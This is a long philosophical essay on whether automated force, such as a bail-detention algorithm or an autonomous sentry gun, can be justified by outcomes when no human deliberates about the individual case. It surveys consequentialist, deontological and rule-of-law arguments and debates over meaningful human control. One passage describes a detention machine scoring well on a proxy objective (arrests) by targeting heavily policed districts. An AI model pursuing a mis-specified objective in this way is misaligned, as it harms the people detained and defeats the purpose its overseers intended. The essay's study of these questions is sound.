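# Can the use of force be justified by its outcome if no human could deliberate about it?

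## What the question asks

Courts, police forces and armies use force, which means physically harming or restraining people against their will, such as by killing, wounding, arresting or detaining them. Coercion is broader and means making people comply by force or the threat of it, so it also includes fines and court orders. Traditionally, an official or soldier has decided in each case whom to use force on. Automated systems can now do some or all of this work, and may do it better on some measures. If a system's choices about whom to detain or shoot have better results than people's choices would have had, do those results justify the force, even where no person could think about the individual case? Moral philosophers, lawyers and political theorists have written about parts of this question, mostly in separate literatures with different vocabularies. Two invented cases help show how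 the parts are related.

### Two cases

Suppose the police in a city arrest 10,000 people in a year. If the courts released all of them, 1,000 would each commit one violent offence. Judges look at every case and detain 2,000 people, of whom 400 would have offended. That leaves 600 offences, and 1,600 people in jail who would have hurt nobody. If a machine decided instead, it would also detain 2,000 people, but 600 of them would have offended, which would leave 400 offences and 1,400 needless detentions.

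An option is optimal by outcome when it is the best available on a stated measure of results. Of these two options, the machine is better on two measures, with 200 fewer offences and 200 fewer needless detentions. These are actual results, not expected ones, because the case stipulates what everybody would have done. Nobody running a real court knows what the people detained would have done if released, so researchers who compare judges with algorithms have to estimate it.

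Even with the machine, 70 per cent of the people detained would have committed no violent offence, compared with 80 per cent under the judges. The figures also don't show how far the two groups of detainees overlap. If the machine's 1,400 harmless detainees are all among the judges' 1,600, no harmless person is worse off under the machine. It is more likely, though, that some of the 1,400 are people a judge would have released.

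The other case concerns killing. An automated gun guards the gate of a military post. A man runs at the gate holding something that the gun's software classifies as a weapon. He appears to be an attacker, but nobody has confirmed it. If he is one, people inside will die unless the gun fires at once, before anyone could look at the camera picture and decide.

A gun like this is an autonomous weapon, which means that once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on such weapons, also uses a sentry gun as an example. While it is on, the gun selects targets and fires by itself, although a commander might seem to control it because they can switch it on and off. Armed forces already own weapons that work this way, often for situations where human oversight is impossible or impractical.

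### How deliberation drops out

Human deliberation here means a person's weighing of reasons for and against an action in the case at hand, with the power to decide otherwise. A clerk who must sign whatever the machine prints does not deliberate, however carefully he reads it, because he has no power to decide otherwise. In advance deliberation, people weigh reasons before any case arises, when they set a system's rules, its limits and its place of use. The commander of the post may have done a great deal of that. In the question, "no human could deliberate" refers to the absence of deliberation about this runner or this defendant, which can come about in four ways.

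Speed is the plainest. At the gate there is no time, and hiring more guards to watch the screen would not create any.

Opacity can obstruct deliberation even when there is plenty of time. A judge might have a whole afternoon with a machine's output, say a risk score of eight out of ten, and still be unable to find out what the score is based on. She can think about the defendant and about whether to trust the machine, but she cannot weigh the machine's grounds. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) starts from virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with good character, and treats whether to delegate to an opaque system at all as the basic question. It argues that a person who is right to delegate should, by the time the decision is due, be very near the limit of their own ability to judge reliably. The commander easily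 meets this standard. The judge seems to fail it, unless one thinks that picking 400 future offenders in 2,000 tries shows how little reliable judgement she had to begin with.

Deliberation may also be impossible because there are too many cases, or too much information behind each one. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, imagines a commander who believes that there is a hostage on one of several trucks and tells a software agent to work out which. The agent is built on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. It can choose which sensors to use and which reports to trust, and it returns a probable answer with its reasoning. The commander can still weigh that answer, but the agent has based it on more data than a staff could read. Davidovic argues that human judgement becomes ineffectual in that part of the chain of decisions leading to an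 attack. When the problem is the number of cases, the obstacle is partly the cost of employing enough people to consider them. Ten thousand bail decisions at half an hour each would take 5,000 hours, roughly a working year for three judges.

Finally, an institution may remove the human step. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, describe public bodies that slide into full automation with no way for human judgement to intervene, which they think tends to happen by omission. The detention case above is of this kind, since judges were deciding all 10,000 cases before the machine arrived and could have continued to do so.

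Keeping a person in the process does not by itself change any of this. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes to military AI in nine countries, cites earlier literature to make the point that being formally "in the loop" is not enough. The person must also understand what the system is doing, follow it in real time, be able to step in, and answer for the result.

The word "could" covers different situations. No staffing plan would let a person deliberate before the gun fires at the runner, so a defender of the gun can plead necessity, although somebody chose to install a gun instead of a thicker wall. In the detention case, a person could have deliberated, but somebody arranged for no one to do so. A defender of the detention machine therefore has to argue that preventing 200 offences and 200 needless detentions is worth losing whatever the change removed, if it removed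 anything of value.

### Why force needs more justification than a refused loan

Research on delegating decisions to algorithms tends to group very different decisions together. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs* (2025) lists bail, child protection hearings, tenancies and credit in a single sentence. Grouping them is sensible for some purposes, since the statistics may look much the same. But the cases differ morally, and not only in how much harm they do. A refused loan can ruin a business, which is worse for most people than a night in a cell.

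The difference is in what the person had a right to. Someone who gets a recommendation can ignore it. Someone who is refused a bank loan is ordinarily where she was before she asked, and she had no claim on the bank's money, though she may well have had a claim to fair treatment. The man at the gate has a right not to be shot, unless something has removed or outweighed that right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) calls killing and harming paradigmatic wrongs. On the standard view, they are wrong because people have stringent rights against such treatment, so any permission to do them needs explaining.

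The same goes for locking people up. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* starts from the premise that imprisoning someone is typically impermissible, so a theory of punishment has to show what makes it permissible to imprison people whom a court has convicted. No court has yet convicted the 2,000 people in the detention case of the offence for which the police arrested them, let alone of one they might commit next. Force is also hard to reverse. A bank can reconsider, but a court that releases and compensates a detainee cannot return the months he was held, and nothing reverses a killing.

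Humans must justify their use of force too, so the judges' 1,600 needless detentions need defending as much as the machine's 1,400. Releasing everyone would also leave 1,000 victims, and holding fire at the gate may lead to the deaths of the people inside. It is disputed whether harm to those victims matters as much as harm the state itself inflicts, because many moral theories treat causing a harm as worse than failing to prevent it.

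### The terms of the dispute

Consequentialism is the view that an act's rightness depends only on how good its consequences are compared with those of the alternatives. For a consequentialist who cares only about violent offences and needless detentions, the switch from judges to machine is right. Most consequentialists count other things too, and they disagree about which consequences matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* distinguishes judging an act by its actual consequences from judging it by its foreseen or likely ones. Suppose the man at the gate was carrying a camera tripod. Shooting him was wrong if actual consequences are what count, assuming no hidden benefit came of it, but it may have been right if likely consequences count instead.

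A deontological constraint is a moral limit on what may be done to a person, even when crossing it would produce a better result. In the standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) calls Transplant, a surgeon has five dying patients and one healthy one whose organs would save them all. Killing the one would leave four more people alive, but nearly everybody thinks the surgeon must not do it. Some deontologists regard such constraints as absolute. McNaughton and Rawling note in *Deontological ethics* (2011) that others allow them to give way, especially when nothing else would avert a catastrophe. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins count an objection to autonomous weapons as deontological if it would still apply in a war where the weapons achieved a just cause with the fewest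 casualties among civilians, enemy soldiers and one's own side. The complaint that present-day software confuses farmers with fighters is not deontological by this test, since better software would fix the problem.

A pro tanto reason always has some weight but can be outweighed. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for lunch and on the way you find an injured cyclist. You ought to help the cyclist, but the promise still counts for something, which is why you owe your friend an apology. Much of the disagreement about automated force concerns whether the lack of human deliberation is a pro tanto reason against using force, and how much weight it has.

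A person is liable to be harmed in a given way if, through their own conduct, they have lost the right not to be. If a jealous man is trying to murder you and you can save your life only by killing him, you do not wrong him by doing so. In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, McMahan (2005) distinguishes liability from desert. To say that someone deserves to die implies a reason to kill him even if everyone could be kept safe without it, whereas liability alone gives no such reason. Philosophers disagree about what makes a person liable. McMahan's test case is a careful driver whose well-kept car goes out of control through freak bad luck and heads for a pedestrian. He holds that the driver is blameless but still liable, because he chose to set a dangerous object moving and knew there was a small risk, though many find this view too harsh.

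Harming someone who is not liable can still be permissible, but on different grounds. In the trolley case, a bystander diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track, where it kills one workman. The workman has done nothing to lose his right not to be killed. In McMahan's terms, the bystander infringes that right but does not violate it, because violating a right means acting against it without justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on self-defence explains that such a lesser-evil justification requires the good achieved to exceed the harm by a substantial margin. Many people also think that the workman's family has a claim to compensation, while the murderer's family has none. It therefore matters a good deal in both invented cases whether the people harmed are liable or are chosen only because harming them does the least damage overall.

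Procedural justice is fairness in how a decision is reached, as distinct from fairness in its result. A judge who convicts a guilty man by tossing a coin has reached the right result by an unjust procedure.

### The act, the delegation and the institution

People who disagree about automated force are sometimes judging different things. In the case of the man with the tripod, one can judge the act of shooting him at that moment. One can also judge the commander's choice to delegate, which he made weeks earlier on the evidence he had then, perhaps after thorough testing. Or one can judge the army as an institution, which bought the gun, wrote the rules for its use and decides whether to hold an inquiry. These verdicts can differ. The killing may have wronged the man even though the choice to switch on the gun was reasonable, and the army may also be at fault because it compensates nobody and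 investigates nothing. In the detention case, similarly, the totals bear mainly on the choice to delegate and are very little help in judging whether a particular detainee was wronged by his own detention.

A single act can be judged in more than one way. In Austin's (1956) classic distinction, a person who offers a justification accepts responsibility but denies that the act was bad, while a person who offers an excuse admits that the act was bad but does not accept full responsibility. *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law* illustrates the difference with two answers to the question "Why did you hit him?" "I had to protect myself" is a justification, and "He had been winding me up all afternoon and I finally lost my temper" is an excuse. A permissible act is one that the agent may do, and an excusable act is a wrong one for which the agent deserves less blame or none.

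It is hard to say whether a mistaken use of force is justified or only excused. McMahan describes a villain who points a gun at you and begins to squeeze the trigger. You both reasonably believe the gun is loaded, but it is not. If you kill him, you might say that your reasonable belief justified you, or only that it excuses you. McMahan finds it odd that a mistake of fact could make an act right. *Justifications and Excuses* (2004) traces part of the disagreement to whether "justified" describes the action or the person who does it. The difference between justification and excuse can seem minor when a human guard at the gate shoots the man with the tripod, since few people would blame the guard. It matters more with an automated gun, which has no fear or honest effort to excuse it. If the shooting was wrong, only the people who built the gun, bought it or switched it on could have an excuse.

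Legitimacy is an institution's right to make and enforce decisions over people, including decisions they think mistaken. A mob that breaks down a burglar's door and locks him up has no right to hold him, even if he is guilty. A properly constituted court may convict an innocent person after a fair trial, and most people would say that it still had the authority to decide the case. Engin and colleagues distinguish legitimacy from ability, the practical power to act, and argue that governing well requires both. They call ability without legitimacy "authoritarian efficiency". In the detention case, the fall from 600 offences to 400 is evidence of ability, but not evidence that the city had the right to hand the decision to a machine.

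## The case from better outcomes

Consequentialists hold that a machine's use of force is justified if it has better consequences than a person's use of force would have had, and better than using no force at all, whether or not anyone deliberated about it. On this view, deliberation is worth doing when it improves the result, and people should stop doing it when it makes the result worse, much as a hospital stops using a test that misleads its doctors. The view is less crude than this summary suggests, because its defenders distinguish two things that the question treats as one.

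### What makes an act right, and how to choose one

A criterion of rightness states what makes an act right, while a decision procedure is a method for choosing what to do. Consider a paramedic who treats a crash victim by working down a checklist, which is her decision procedure. By a consequentialist criterion, the treatment is right because of what it does for the victim and everyone else it affects. The paramedic is not thinking about those effects, and the victim would probably die if she tried to.

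In *Act-utilitarianism*, Bales (1971) used the distinction to defend act utilitarianism, on which an act is right if no alternative would produce more well-being overall. Critics had objected that the theory was impractical to apply, or that applying it led to paradoxes. Bales replied that they had mistaken an account of what makes acts right for a set of instructions. The theory could be true even if constantly trying to follow it would do a lot of harm. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, uses the name "indirect utilitarianism" for a view that separates what makes acts right from how people should decide, and associates it with the philosophers R. M. Hare and Peter Railton. On such a view, people may do best by relying most of the time on habits, rules and loyalties, which are themselves judged by their results.

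The distinction helps to defend people who act without calculating, but it applies equally to machines. A judge's deliberation, a risk score and a coin toss are all procedures for deciding whom to detain, and on this view only their results determine which is best. If the paramedic can act rightly without deliberating, then deliberation is not what makes acts right, and the best procedure may not include it. Deliberation is valuable on this view only when it improves outcomes, so it has no value at the gate, where it would take too long to help anyone.

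The drawback of this defence is that it leaves open whether to install the gun. Even if only consequences matter, we need evidence to know which procedure has the best results, so philosophy alone can't show that we should use the machine.

### Good choices and good luck

Consequentialists who judge an act by its likely consequences can compare options by their expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that someone is running towards a gate. If he is an attacker and gets through, he will kill five people, and firing will certainly kill him. If p is the probability that he is an attacker, holding fire results in 5p expected deaths and firing results in one. Firing therefore minimises expected deaths when p is more than one in five. If only innocent deaths count, firing results in 1 − p expected deaths, and the threshold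 drops to one in six.

If p was 0.3 for the man with the tripod, firing was the best option by expected outcome, though the worst by actual outcome. (Whether a 30 per cent chance is enough to shoot a man is another matter. The sum shows only which choice minimises expected deaths.)

A bad choice can also turn out well by luck. Suppose a commander installs a gun that nobody has tested, and the first person it shoots is an attacker with a bomb. Even a consequentialist who goes by actual results can say that the shooting was right but that installing untested guns is a terrible way to decide whom to shoot. So one success doesn't vindicate a system, just as the tripod case alone doesn't condemn one. The case for the detention machine is stronger than the case for the gun, because 10,000 cases usually leave less room for luck than one does.

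### The price of a needless detention

Let c be the badness of one violent offence and d the badness of one needless detention, on whatever scale the city uses. The table adds two options to the original pair: a second machine that detains more people, and releasing everyone.

| Option | Offences | Needless detentions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 600 | 1,600 | 600c + 1,600d |
| Machine that detains 2,000 | 400 | 1,400 | 400c + 1,400d |
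| Machine that detains 2,400 | 400 | 1,800 | 400c + 1,800d |
| Release everyone | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000c |

The original machine improves on the judges by 200c + 200d. This is a gain for any positive weights c and d, so a city council divided over crime and liberty could vote for the machine without resolving its disagreement.

Most real choices are less clear-cut. Suppose the only machine available is the one that detains 2,400 people, of whom 600 would have offended. It prevents 200 more offences than the judges do, but it also detains 200 more harmless people. The net reduction in harm is now 200c − 200d, so the machine is better only if c exceeds d, meaning that a violent offence is worse than a needless detention. A stabbing is surely worse than a night in a cell, but it is much less clear that a shove outside a pub is worse than four months in jail and the loss of a job. Better prediction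 would not settle this, because the example already stipulates what everyone would have done. Somebody has to judge how bad the two things are, and if the council doesn't, the engineer who sets the machine's cut-off for detention in effect will.

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same point about machine learning in general. Every application needs an objective function, a formula that turns the system's results into a single number that training tries to raise or lower. Calling a system optimal means that it scores well on a formula people chose.

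Whether a policy is optimal also depends on which alternatives are considered. Releasing everyone results in a total harm of 1,000c, which is less than the original machine's total if a needless detention is more than three-sevenths as bad as a violent offence. A council that thinks it is that bad should use neither the judges nor the machine. So even if a machine does better than the judges at every possible weighting, it doesn't follow that the city should detain anybody.

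The sum so far also leaves out the 600 detainees who would have offended. Jail is just as unpleasant for them, and a utilitarian who gives equal weight to everyone's suffering has no reason to ignore theirs. If every detention causes harm d, the original machine reduces total harm by only 200c, because it detains as many people as the judges do. The second machine then does better than the judges only if c is more than 2d.

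A consequentialist can include the value of deliberation in the calculation. Suppose a hearing before a human judge is worth h to each defendant, apart from its effect on the verdict. Switching to the original machine then loses 10,000h, but on the table's figures the machine still gives the better outcome unless h is more than a fiftieth of c and d together. Hearings may be worth that much, but a consequentialist who values them in this way must be willing to give them up if doing so prevents enough offences. People who believe in a right to a hearing refuse to make that trade.

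### Soldiers' lives and soldiers' crimes

In writing on war, the argument from outcomes began with the safety of an army's own soldiers. Bradley Strawser's 2010 principle of unnecessary risk forbids commanders to expose soldiers to potentially lethal risks that the task does not require. Strawser used it to argue that an army acting justly has a duty to replace crewed aircraft with remotely piloted ones if it can do so without a significant loss of capability. He did not extend the conclusion to autonomous weapons, because he judged that the principled objections to them outweighed the strong reason to protect soldiers.

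The philosopher Erich Riesen thinks Strawser should have gone further. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the Blog of the APA, he adds psychological and moral risk to the risk of death. Drone crews in Nevada are safe from the enemy but can still suffer trauma and guilt, which an autonomous weapon would spare them. On this argument, the weapon only has to obey the law of war as well as a human crew does. Riesen also claims that blame is less bad when many people share it, just as one unit of pain for each of a hundred people is less bad than a hundred units for one person. He grants that sharing blame might make a drone pilot careless, but says it can't affect how a machine behaves. However, it might well affect how the company that builds the machine behaves, which should worry a consequentialist.

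The principle of unnecessary risk protects the guards at the gate, but the runner's only protection under it is the condition that the army be acting justly. The best-known argument that machines would also be safer for people on the other side comes from a 2009 book by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, summarised in Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*. Arkin relied mainly on a survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army's medical command. It found a disturbing number of war crimes that soldiers admitted or had seen and not reported, along with much ignorance of what a war crime is. Arkin asked only that a robot do better than the average soldier, and a robot does not get tired or frightened or want revenge for a dead friend.

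His design includes software that blocks firing unless the law of war and the rules for that mission permit it. When the software can't identify a target with enough confidence, the robot holds fire. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* applies this design to the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. A robot with the hospital's coordinates on its list of protected places would not have fired unless a human had overridden it.

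Arkin's most attractive point is that a robot can wait when hesitating might get a soldier killed, since the robot may only need replacing. But this advantage depends on where the robot is. The gun at the gate is protecting people, who could be killed if it hesitates and the runner is an attacker. Holding fire when in doubt is also a choice that the designers make, and another army could choose to have its robots fire instead.

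### Humans as the problem

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Heller, a professor of international law, uses decades of psychological research to support the same conclusion. He argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his anger. He writes that "humans are the problem, not the solution" when it comes to obeying the law of war, because real people are bad at the judgements it requires and worse at them in combat.

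He does not think a supervisor with a veto would solve it either, because people trust a reliable machine too much and a doubtful one too little. His example of too little trust is the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner after the ship's operators ignored information from its combat system that the aircraft was climbing.

Heller is impatient with objections that would still stand if the machines killed fewer civilians. He says that nobody can refute them, because one either accepts their premises or doesn't, but that anyone who accepts them must also accept the additional deaths. Many critics are unwilling to accept those deaths. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who have a principled objection, allow that a fall in civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might override it. For such critics, it matters how large the benefit is and whether there is evidence for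 it.

Schwarz and Renic (2025) attack that evidence in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*. They deny that effectiveness is the only standard for judging war, but they also answer Heller's argument about effectiveness. They accept that human soldiers are deeply flawed, but object that Heller compares them with an idealised machine instead of the machines that armies actually have. They trace two of his figures to companies with products to sell. One, an accuracy of 94.78 per cent, is for a system that sorts photographs of consumer goods. The other, of nearly 95 per cent, comes from a promotional video for a product that detects hidden weapons in places like shopping malls.

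Even if both figures are honestly reported, they are a poor guide to how the gun would perform on a battlefield. Suppose that one in every thousand people who approach the gate is an attacker, and that the gun's software correctly identifies 95 per cent of attackers and 95 per cent of harmless people. It will flag about fifty harmless people for every attacker it catches. Schwarz and Renic add that armies have limited data for training such systems, some of it artificial, and that small differences between the training data and the real setting can cause a system to make mistakes.

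In his rejoinder, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) agrees that the companies' promises deserve suspicion but says his argument never relied on a perfect machine. Under his "strictly relational" test, an army may use an autonomous weapon in a given kind of combat only if it can show that the weapon can obey the law there at least as well as human soldiers. He thinks weapons may pass this test soon in the air and at sea, but decades from now, or never, in close fighting in crowded cities. He points out that soldiers, like machines, have to act in situations their training did not cover. He adds that a machine can practise more situations because it needs no sleep, and that no exercise can give a soldier a realistic fear of death. If machines never do better, he says, he will gladly join the campaign to ban them.

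The relational test is the right one for a consequentialist, and it largely answers the charge of idealisation, because it permits nothing until a real machine has matched real soldiers. For the same reason, it permits very little without a proper comparison of machines and soldiers. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller (2022) found that systematic comparisons of this kind were completely absent from the debate. Marta Bo, another of Heller's critics, points out that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. Heller calls this a legitimate concern, though he thinks laboratory studies and records of soldiers' marksmanship partly address it. Another problem is that the army that has to prove its case will usually hold the data and want the weapon.

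Heller says that his view, unlike his critics', is a prediction that could turn out to be false, but this is only partly true. The claim that machines will "one day" do better has no date, so no number of failures could refute it. An army would need a claim about a particular weapon in a particular kind of fighting, which a test could show to be false.

A more serious difficulty is that an army can obey the law more often and still do more harm. Suppose soldiers carry out 100 attacks and wrongly hit civilians in ten of them. Machines make this mistake in only one attack in twenty, but they find targets so quickly that the army carries out 300 attacks, and 15 of them hit civilians. Such speed is plausible, since Schwarz and Renic cite a report that an operator using Project Maven, an American targeting programme, could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour. Heller concedes that the law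 of war authorises as much violence as it restrains, and that his assumption that compliance minimises suffering is not self-evident. A consequentialist has to defend that assumption, because the consequentialist case depends on how much suffering results.

### Why a consequentialist might keep the judge

Valuing deliberation only for its results is no reason to eliminate it everywhere. Judges and guards do more than make predictions, and some of their other work has good consequences that a comparison of error rates can leave out.

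A machine pursues the objective people gave it, which may not be the one they wanted. Suppose the city has records of arrests but not of offences, so it trains the detention machine to prevent arrests. The machine could score well by detaining people from districts where the police make the most arrests, even if people elsewhere commit just as many offences. A judge who keeps seeing the same kind of defendant from the same few streets might notice that something is wrong. She might also miss the problem or share the bias, but she can ask what purpose reducing arrests is meant to serve. Nothing in the machine's objective would lead it to do this.

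Machines that run the same software also tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. Fifty human guards at separate gates, each with an independent one per cent chance of shooting somebody by mistake on any night, would average half a mistaken shooting per night. So would fifty copies of one automated gun, if each shoots somebody by mistake in a rare kind of fog that comes one night in a hundred. But the guards will almost never shoot ten people on one night, while the guns will sometimes shoot fifty. A consequentialist should be indifferent between the two if harms simply add up, but often they don't. A neighbouring country, for example, might take fifty shootings along its border for the start of a war. However, engineers who find the fault can correct all fifty guns at once, which nobody can do with guards.

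Automation can make mistakes harder to find. A city learns whether a defendant was dangerous only if it releases him. When judges disagree, lenient ones release people whom strict ones would have jailed, and the city gradually finds out which judges were right. If one machine decides every case using a single risk cut-off, nobody who scores above it is released, and the city can't discover that the cut-off is too low. A consequentialist therefore has some reason to let judges who disagree with the machine decide some cases, even if they are wrong more often than it is. Releasing a few high-scoring defendants at random would also produce the information, but the policy would be hard to explain to the victim if one of them committed a crime.

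Safer force is easier to use, and in war this is the effect most likely to offset its benefits. If a government loses fewer soldiers, its voters have less reason to object. Heller considers this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons and strengthens it by citing survey experiments in two Western countries, in which support for military action fell as the number of foreign civilian deaths rose. Weapons that spare civilians may therefore also make wars easier to start. If each war killed 30 per cent fewer people, 43 per cent more wars of the same size would cancel the gain.

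Heller and Riesen both answer that the objection applies equally to drones and to most weapons that keep soldiers out of danger. That is a fair reply to anyone who singles out autonomous weapons as uniquely wicked, but a poor one for a consequentialist, since a harm is no smaller when other weapons also cause it. Riesen gives a better answer in his Blog of the APA post, where he says nobody has shown how far safer weapons encourage war, or that autonomous ones would do so more than earlier weapons did. Heller also thinks it unfair to put soldiers at risk to restrain their leaders, particularly when their country is defending itself. He ends his 2023 article without a resolution, saying that it is right to make war more humane and even more right to end it, but that doing the first makes the second harder.

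These are reasons for caution about particular systems, and some consequentialists would turn that caution into a rule. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should recommend making moral decisions mostly by rules. Rule-consequentialists go further and hold that an act is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. A rule that a person must decide before the state locks anyone up might pass this test even if a machine would do better in some cities, because governments with bad machines will also claim to have good ones. The test could equally favour a rule that lets any system take over once independent auditors have shown that it does better. Which rule is best depends on how often the auditors would be wrong or corrupt. Rule-consequentialism protects human deliberation more than weighing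 outcomes case by case does, but that protection still depends on evidence about which rule has the best consequences.

### Values that share no scale

The sums in this section all put offences and detentions on one scale, but such a scale may not exist. Two values are incommensurable if, like height and weight, they have no common unit. Incommensurability alone doesn't prevent people from choosing well, because they can often rank things that they can't measure in the same unit. In Goodman's example, there may be no common unit for the enjoyment of watching television and of falling in love, yet few people would struggle to choose between them. Incomparability is a stronger condition, in which no ranking is possible.

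The philosopher Ruth Chang, whose view Goodman defends, thinks that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. She calls such options "on a par". Her argument also applies to the city. Suppose there would be 600 offences and 1,600 needless detentions with the judges, and 400 and 1,800 with the machine, and the council can't say that either is better. If the two were equally good, the smallest improvement to one would make it better. But if the judges detained one fewer harmless person, the council still wouldn't think them clearly better. The original options were therefore not equal, and no fixed values of c and d can represent the council's view, since any fixed values would make one option better or the two equal.

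A defender of optimisation can reply that the council doesn't know how bad a needless detention is. Chang answers this kind of objection by pointing out that someone who has tasted both apple pie and lemon sorbet knows everything about which she finds tastier, and may still face a hard choice. This is fairly convincing for desserts, because the chooser is the authority on her own taste, but less so for the city, because no councillor is an authority on how bad four months in jail is for a stranger. Ignorance may therefore still explain why the council finds its choice hard, and if it does, the council needs better information about what jail does to people.

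Even if Chang is right, the objection does not apply to every case. The original machine causes fewer offences and fewer needless detentions than the judges do, so it is better on both counts, and no common scale is needed to compare them. The problem arises when one kind of harm falls and another rises, as with the second machine. Chang thinks that a person facing options on a par can still choose rationally by committing herself to one of them, which gives her a new reason to choose it. Goodman concludes that only people can make such commitments, although they can then build them into a machine.

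That conclusion requires people to choose the trade-off but not to consider each defendant, since the council could commit itself to a ratio of c to d before the first arrest. But Goodman also warns that there is no obvious way to tell in advance when hard choices will come up. For example, a defendant may be the only person looking after a disabled brother, and the council may never have thought about such a case when it weighed offences against detentions.

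## The case that people deliberate beforehand

A consequentialist can accept force without deliberation if the results are good enough. Other defenders of automated force think that deliberation matters but deny that a machine eliminates it. In their view, the commander who sets up an automated gun has already done the thinking that a guard would otherwise do, and has had more time for it. If they are right, hardly any real system uses force that no human could deliberate about, because somebody decided where the gun would stand and what it would fire at.

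### Limits set in advance

This argument usually comes up in debates about "meaningful human control". Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013, when he wanted the British government to require such control over individual attacks. It became popular before anyone had defined it in detail. In *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood (2026) objects to reading it as a requirement that a person directly control every attack. On that reading, no weapon that selects its own targets can qualify, so the requirement amounts to a ban on such weapons. It would also rule out anti-missile systems that armed forces have used for decades with little complaint.

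Wood discusses weapons that are "off the loop", meaning nobody can guide or stop them after launch. He argues that people can control even these weapons by limiting what can happen. The hardware sets some limits, since a weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. The commander adds limits on place and time, such as a timer that switches the weapon off after an hour, and sets targeting parameters, the conditions an object must meet before the weapon fires at it.

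Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that finds targets by radar, engine noise and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this keeps it away from building sites and farmland, or uses it only at night, when tanks are still in the field but farmers are asleep. If tanks and similar civilian vehicles may both be present, he can also require a camera to confirm the target, or load a list of markings that the weapon must not fire at. When the weapon then destroys a tank, it hits a target the commander intended, although he never saw it.

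Wood uses Sean Welsh's terms to distinguish the "policy loop", where people set the rules, from the "firing loop", where the machine carries them out. He thinks control requires people only in the policy loop. He calls a weapon used this way "will-extending" and contrasts it with "will-offloading" systems, such as software that recommends targets to an officer who has come to trust it more than himself. Wood thinks this officer controls nothing, even though he makes the final choice. On this account, a commander who thinks hard before launching an autonomous weapon may have more control than an officer who approves every strike.

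The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a stricter standard, under which a system must respond to the moral reasons that bear on the situation. Wood replies with an example in which he sets his office thermostat to suit himself, forgetting that the cold may make a visitor with a medical condition ill. The thermostat doesn't respond to the visitor's needs, but Wood still controls it and is at fault. Similarly, he says that a person who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the weapon and is grossly negligent.

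These examples show that control does not by itself justify the use of force. If the reckless shooter has meaningful control, it may make him answerable for his actions, but it does nothing to justify them. Wood accepts this and says he is not arguing for autonomous weapons, only against the claim that a lack of control rules them out. He also assumes that armies act in good faith, that commanders understand their weapons well enough to foresee the likely results, and that the weapons do not keep learning in the field. The commander at the gate therefore needs good reasons for his limits as well as the power to set them.

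His task is also harder than the one in Wood's example. A tank is a kind of object, and radar can measure many of its features, but whether a man is an attacker depends on what he is trying to do. The commander can fence off the approach, light it, put up signs and switch on the gun only during a curfew, so that few harmless people will come running. These precautions make it more likely, but not certain, that a runner is an attacker, since the man with the tripod may not have seen the sign.

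### The rule of law as a reason to automate

Unlike Wood, who treats an autonomous weapon as a tool, MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, treats it as a deputy, much like a soldier or police officer whom others send out but do not directly control. But he agrees with Wood that the important thinking can be done beforehand.

MacIntosh starts from the division of labour in the law, in which legislators make laws, judges interpret them, and the police arrest people who appear to have broken them. Officials at each level carry out decisions from above more or less automatically, and nobody faults a constable for not having written the criminal code. The rule of law is meant to let people live under principles that officials apply impartially, and MacIntosh, like Arkin, thinks that machines could apply them without human weaknesses. The machines' programmers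 may have those weaknesses, but they work at leisure and away from danger, and colleagues, overseers and interest groups check their work. MacIntosh concludes that the values behind the rule of law require people to automate its enforcement as far as possible. He imagines a country that wants to arm one side in a civil war but fears that that side's fighters will use the weapons for revenge. The country could instead send autonomous weapons that it had programmed itself, which could fight the war without taking revenge.

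MacIntosh recognises that this may depend on what law is. On what he calls the rote conception, law consists of clear rules that officials apply literally. On the deliberation conception, it is a continuing argument about what the rules mean and whether they fit the case. Automation suits the rote conception better, but MacIntosh thinks machines could produce good enough law on either. He describes a machine that picks at random among the interpretations it is given, looks for statements in past cases that support its pick, and gives the verdict if it finds them. People who didn't know how it worked might find the verdict plausible. However, if another defensible interpretation would have freed the defendant, he was sentenced because of a random choice, whether or not he finds out.

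MacIntosh concedes that understanding the law includes knowing that one should sometimes break it, and he doubts that there is always another law that permits this. A machine that obeyed blindly would therefore fail as an enforcer, and one that took a full part in the law would also need moral judgement. Until such a machine exists, his argument works best for rules that rarely need exceptions. Two of his examples, parking enforcement and income tax, fit that description better than arrests do.

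Perfect enforcement can also change a law's effect without anyone amending it. Suppose a legislature makes breaking a curfew an arrestable offence, expecting the police to catch one violator in a hundred and to let nurses walk home. If machines then detain every violator, including nurses, each detention follows the law, but the legislators never deliberated about a policy of detaining everyone who breaks it.

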